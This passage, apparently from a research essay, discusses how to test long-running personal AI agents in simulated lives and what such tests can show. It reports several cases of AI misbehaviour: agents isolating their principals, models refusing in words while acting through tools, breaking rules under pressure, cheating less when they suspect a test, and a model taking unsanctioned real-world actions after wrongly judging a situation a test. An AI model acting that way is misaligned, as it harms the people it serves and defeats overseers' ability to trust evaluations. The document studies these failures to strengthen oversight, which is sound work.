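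Each simulated life also needs two comparison runs, one with no agent and one in which a simple program pays the bills and renews the prescriptions but makes no other decisions. If the simple program does nearly as well as the agent, the principal gains little from letting the agent make the other decisions.

#### Separating the three sources of divergence

The final welfare score can't tell researchers why an agent failed. For that, they can pause the simulation on certain dates, copy it, and compare four possible choices in the same situation:

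- *B*, the best choice given the principal's present wishes.
- *O*, the best choice given the wishes they had at 45.
- *F*, the choice of a fresh copy of the agent, which gets the stated goal and the facts of the case but none of the old agent's notes.
- *S*, the choice of the agent that has served all along.

Each choice gets points according to the principal's present wishes. The total loss then splits into three parts:

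B − S = (B − O) + (O − F) + (F − S)

The first part is the loss from preference change. The second comes from the stated goal, because even a fresh agent that follows it falls short of what the principal originally wanted. The third comes from goal drift, because the serving agent differs from the fresh one only in its history.

Suppose friends invite the principal, now 68, on a three-week walking trip. Going for all three weeks is worth 10 points to them. At 45, when work mattered more, they would have gone for one week, which is worth 7 points to them today. A fresh agent told to keep them alive and well books a gentle weekend near home, worth 4. The agent that has been serving them for years declines the invitation, which is worth 0. Preference change accounts for 3 of the 10 points lost (10 − 7), the incomplete goal for 3 (7 − 4) and goal drift for 4 (4 − 0).

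The last part can be negative, because a serving agent has learned things about its principal that a fresh copy doesn't know. This useful learning could hide harmful drift. A second fresh copy, given everything the principal has said but not the agent's own summaries, would help separate the learning from the drift. Single decisions will also give erratic results, so researchers would need to average over many.

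Researchers should test the measures by planting known faults. Deleting an instruction from the agent's memory when the principal is 60 should increase the drift part, and adding the missing attribute to the stated goal should shrink the second part. The first part should be zero in lives where the principal's wishes never change.

#### Measuring the agent's influence

The formula misses an important case. If the agent has talked the principal out of enjoying company, the principal no longer wants to go on the trip. Judged by their present wishes, they lose nothing by declining it, and all three parts of the formula could be zero.

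Comparing the simulated life with the agent to the one without it shows how much the agent changed the person's values. Suppose the person gives friendship a weight of 0.3 at age 45. At 68, the weight is 0.28 in the life without the agent and 0.1 in the life with it. The agent caused this difference of 0.18. The scheduled changes don't affect the difference because they happen in both lives.

Good influence can produce a gap as well as bad, as when an agent helps its principal discover painting. To help distinguish the two, researchers can score the whole life with the agent and the whole life without it by three sets of wishes: the principal's at 45, at 75 with the agent, and at 75 without it. If the life with the agent scores higher on all three, the agent is probably a good one. If it scores higher only by the wishes the agent helped to create, the agent may be doing to its principal what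 the conspiracy theories did to Bob.

#### Judges and scores

Code can count the bills paid, evenings out and instructions broken. Other questions, such as whether the agent misled or pressured the principal, need a judge that reads the conversations. Language models are useful for this but unreliable. In the mixed town of Emergence World, a judge model flagged 28 possible deceptions. Akkil and colleagues checked them against the records and confirmed 12, found 7 to be wrong and couldn't verify the other 9. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of theft.

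The judge model should therefore only flag cases for researchers to check against the simulation's records. People should also read a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag, without knowing which agent produced them. The simulated principal can also rate the agent every year, and a high rating while the principal's welfare is falling would itself be a warning.

A principal's early death can distort the results. If researchers average wellbeing only over the years the principal is alive, an agent can look better because its unhappiest principals died young. If they count every year after death as zero, they favour a long life over a good one, even though the principal may have asked the agent not to. It seems best to report length and quality of life separately, year by year. A single figure at age 75 would also hide the fact that an agent did well for twelve years and badly for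 eighteen.

The main obstacle is probably cost. Simulating twenty lives of thirty years each would take 36 to 60 billion tokens for one agent, at the rate Vending-Bench 2 uses them. Researchers could do this more cheaply by running two or three lives in full and skipping most of the quiet weeks in the rest. If the shortened lives show much less goal drift than the full ones, researchers will know that the missing weeks mattered.

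## What simulated trajectories can and cannot show

Drift in a simulation is evidence about a deployed agent only if the agent caused the drift and would act the same way outside the simulation. Suppose the principal in the thirty-year test ends up with half the friends they would have had without the agent. A deployed agent might do the same to a real person. But the loss could also come from the language model that plays the principal, or from code that makes simulated friendships fade too fast.

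### Stories about agents

*LifeKeeper Diaries* falls short of this standard because it contains no agent. A language model writes everything that happens in the story, so the AI never tries something and finds that it doesn't work. An entry in which the human hasn't left the house since 2031 shows which plot the prompt tends to produce.

One reader complained that the story went much the same way whatever the AI's personality. This more likely reflects how models tell such stories than an effect of the instruction, because one model wrote all sixteen characters from the same premise, and protective machines that go too far are a familiar plot. If sixteen agents with different priorities really did all end up confining their humans, that would be an important finding about the instruction.

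Using a different model might not have added much variety. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 3,000 real dilemmas from Reddit, with possible actions that each expressed a different value. The values the models favoured correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair, whether American or Chinese, while the correlation between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Models were also slightly worse at choosing the action that fitted a value when they had to play someone who held it.

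The stories can still suggest failures to test for, and overprotection is a good one.

### What models say and what they do

Researchers could instead ask a model what it would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) checked how well this works, using nine tests of behaviour such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policies. They measured how often each model misbehaved in various conditions, then asked the model to predict those rates.

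| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| How other models had behaved, without asking anyone | 0.53 |

When a model describes itself, it therefore seems to be mostly describing AI assistants in general. Models also predicted less harmful behaviour when the question was about them. Larger models were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

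Models also often misdescribe their own habits on everyday tasks. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models do 86 such tasks and recorded habits such as whether they asked questions first or stated their assumptions. The models described 50.9% of their own habits correctly, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* found an average correlation of only 0.11 between agents' behavior and their answers to personality questionnaires, across 345,667 recorded runs by 80 models.

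However, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models trained to be harmful rated themselves as more harmful, and that these ratings tracked their measured behaviour. So a model may be able to report a large change in itself, but the drift of a personal agent over a few years would probably be much smaller.

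People aren't very consistent either. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the values people claimed on a questionnaire and the values their choices expressed, compared with 0.32 for models. But those choices were also answers to written questions, and nobody had to act on them.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) explains why a model's answers to a questionnaire can differ from its actions as an agent. In the paper's example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to answer whether it would. An agent working inside the company would instead find a cheerful email about the new version among others about lunch plans and fire safety. It would have to work out what the email meant and come up with the idea of copying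 itself. It would also have tools, memory and feedback from each step, none of which the questionnaire provides.

A personal agent makes decisions such as whether to accept an invitation for Friday when its principal has a poor sleep score and a calendar that already looks full. It is never asked whether it would isolate its principal, and any current model would presumably answer "no" if it were.

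A model's words and actions can differ even within a single reply. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that all six models tested sometimes refused a harmful request in words while using a tool to carry it out. There were still 219 such cases when the prompts stressed safety. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, words and tool use differed for up to 66% of the requests that models had refused in chat.

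When a new model replaces an old one, an obvious check is to ask the new model whether it will follow the principal's rules. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open models the same role, memories and rules. All three promised full compliance, but under pressure they broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Some replacements changed the agent's behaviour significantly and others didn't, and the promises didn't predict which. The models made their decisions by answering multiple-choice questions, so the study didn't test real actions.

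### Simulated people

The model that plays the principal can be unreliable too. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) studied how well models play people with particular values. They based about 1,200 personas on participants in the World Values Survey and had the personas discuss subjects such as remote work and the retirement age. Each persona had a place on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values (which put physical and economic security first) to self-expression. The personas kept summaries of their past conversations, and a separate model judged which values they expressed.

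Few personas drifted. On the stricter of two measures, 1.9% did with GPT-4o, 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model. These low rates don't show that the personas held their assigned values, because fewer than half expressed those values at the start, and a persona that keeps the wrong values it started with counts as stable. The measure also compares a persona's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, and the average persona had only about six conversations.

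The simulated population ended up quite different from the real one. Personas with moderate positions on both scales fell from 19.8% of the original sample to between 6.6% and 13% by the end, depending on the model. The share with traditional and survival values rose from 10.3% to 18.4% with GPT-4o and to 39.2% with Gemma.

A simulated principal who is supposed to weigh safety against freedom could end up caring mainly about safety. An overprotective agent would then score well on the test because it suits that principal. Researchers should check that the principal's choices match the stored weights before the agent acts.

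A long life story may make this problem worse. Atif and colleagues removed details such as age, job and religion from 82 personas, leaving only the values. With GPT-4o, 71% of these personas then expressed their values, compared with 44% in the full study.

Drift can also come from how the software stores a conversation. When two language models talk, one may mix up who said what and begin to echo the other. Without changing the models, Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, kept a neutral record of each conversation and relabelled it before every turn so that each model's own lines were marked as its own. This reduced persona drift in all three models they tested, and human checkers found no echoing left.

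Echoing is probably the most awkward of these faults for a test of a personal agent, because a simulated principal that echoes the agent slowly comes to agree with it, which is also what researchers would expect to see if the agent were influencing the principal. To tell the two apart, researchers could replace the agent with one that holds the opposite opinions. If the principal drifts toward those opinions just as readily, the fault may lie in the simulated principal.

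### Drift that comes from the assumptions

Some simulations of drift contain no working agents. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that in teams of AI agents in business, detectable drift begins after a median of 73 interactions and affects nearly half the agents by 600, and the success rate on tasks falls from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures are projections from 847 simulated workflows, representing up to 18 months of work, which Rath modelled using the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models. The simulation's own parameters determined what counted as correct.

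A simpler model shows how much can depend on such parameters. Suppose each interaction has a 0.1% chance of starting a lasting drift. After 600 interactions, about 45% of agents (1 − 0.999^600) will have drifted. If the chance is 0.01%, only about 6% will have. Running the simulation a million times would make either figure very precise, but it wouldn't show which chance is closer to the real one.

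Models like these are useful for working out what follows from an assumption. They can predict what real agents will do only if their parameters come from real agents. In Rath's model, drift speeds up from 0.08 to 0.19 points per 50 interactions on a stability index. *Drift No More?* and *ContextEcho* measured actual language models and found that drift mostly levelled off. Even short measurements like these are better evidence than a projection.

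### Agents that suspect a test

Even a perfect simulation can mislead if the agent behaves differently because it suspects a test. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

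A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for saying little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tries to measure how much recognizing a test changes the behaviour of a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. In an environment that tempted it to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% without it, 53% with it). The work took a few days and used a single environment,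 and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that the model recognizes could understate cheating by a factor of about five.

Making a simulation more convincing to the agent is hard. In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, a language model simulated a computer, the web and an email account for two agents that had to earn money or "die". Both soon concluded that they were in a simulation. Telling the agent in a further run that the environment was real seemed to make it more suspicious. The threat of death probably gave the simulation away, and a routine task such as renewing a prescription would raise fewer doubts. But a simulation of thirty years of someone's life, with a divorce, a cancer and a charming visitor, may start to look contrived to the agent.

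Mistaking a real situation for a simulated one is more dangerous than the reverse. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network while the model had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

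A personal agent that misbehaves because it thinks it is in a simulation could do the same with its principal's real savings if it mistakes them for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may be the reason for it.

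### A simulated shop and a real one

The same kind of agent has rarely done the same job both in simulation and in the real world. The best-known case is shopkeeping. In the original Vending-Bench simulation, the more capable models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made money in most runs. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had the slightly newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money in this experiment, called Project Vend.

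Much of the difference came from the customers. Anthropic's staff could message the agent, and they talked it into giving discounts and stocking metal cubes, which it sold at a loss. The simulation couldn't have revealed this weakness because its customers followed a formula and couldn't haggle.

The simulation also gave some warning that these agents could become badly confused about their situation. In one simulated run, a model became convinced that its daily fee was a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The model running a real shop spent part of a day insisting that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody could have predicted those details from the simulation.

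One shop over one month is a small sample, and people who work at an AI company probably enjoy outwitting an AI more than most customers would. The lesson still applies to a personal agent, with everyone in the principal's life in place of the customers. The simulated sister should be able to argue, cry or offer to pay for the flights, and the researchers should make the man with the roof as persuasive as they can.

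Smaller mismatches between simulation and real use matter too. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes agents that understand a request in Hindi or Chinese and choose the right tool, but fill in the details in the user's language when the system expects English. A test conducted in English would miss this error, and a principal who speaks Hindi at home would find that the agent keeps failing to book appointments.

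### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent gets through 300 simulated years, each in a separate run, without a serious failure. If the chance of failure were 1% per run, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the clean record rules out a yearly risk above about 1%, but not a smaller one. In general, the highest risk that remains plausible after a clean record is about 3 divided by the number of runs.

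A risk of 1% a year adds up to 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%, over thirty years.

| One-year runs without a failure | Highest plausible risk per year | The same risk over thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 9,000 | 0.03% | 1% |

The real risk may be far lower than these limits, or zero, but the tests alone can't show that. Simulating 9,000 years would take 540 to 900 billion tokens at Vending-Bench 2's rate.

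The table also assumes that every year is equally risky. In the four-attribute example, the agent with the incomplete goal acts exactly like a good one for the first twelve years, so its flaw would never show up in one-year runs, even a million of them. It would probably show up in all of 300 full-life runs, which total only 9,000 years.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 20 simulated lives with 15 runs each, and the results within a life have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction divides 300 by 1 + 14 × 0.5, so the runs are worth about 38 independent ones, and the highest plausible risk rises to about 8%. If the same flaw in the simulator hides a failure in every run, more runs won't reveal it.

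Simulated runs may provide even less evidence if the agent suspects it is being tested. In the worst case, an agent never fails while it suspects a test. If such an agent suspects one in 96% of 300 runs, only the other 12 are informative, and a clean record leaves a failure risk of up to 22%. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because the 96% came from alignment evaluations rather than everyday errands, and a model that considers the possibility of a test may still behave normally.

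### Where tests work well

The same arithmetic is much more favorable when the goal is to find failures. If an agent ruins 1% of simulated lives, 300 independent lives have a 95% chance of including at least one ruined life. A single example is enough to show that the failure can happen. Researchers can then replay that life from the same seed, change the agent's instructions or memory, and see whether the failure goes away.

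Simulations are also fairly good for comparing designs. If simulated friendships fade too fast, they do so for every agent, so much of the error cancels out in the comparison. Some error remains if the flaw favours one design, as when a security-minded simulated principal favours a cautious agent. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with another model playing the principal and with slower-fading friendships. An agent that wins every time is probably the better one, even if the exact scores are unreliable.

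### Releasing an agent in stages

Some failures appear only in real use. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of its Mythos Preview model, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute favours relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident response plans and repeated authorization.

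A personal agent could begin by recording what it would do while the principal makes every decision alone. This shows how often the two agree before the agent has had much chance to influence anyone. The agent could then take over errands that are easy to undo, such as booking tables, and only later handle payments and medical appointments. If it moves to a new model, it should go back at least one stage.

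Developers could also learn how the agent influences people by choosing at random who gets it first and comparing them with the people still waiting. If, after two years, those with the agent see their friends less than those without it, the difference can't be the result of a simulation that makes friendships fade too fast. Including people in their seventies from the start would provide early evidence about frailty and memory loss, though not about the effects of having lived with an agent since age 45.

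Few people would wait thirty years for their turn, so this comparison can cover only the first part of the arrangement. After that, problems among the earliest users can still alert the developer to risks for later users. If a thousand people start ten years before everyone else, the developer can see how those ten years went before the others begin. The early users face risks that nobody has tested in real life, so their agents should have the tightest limits on what they can do without asking.
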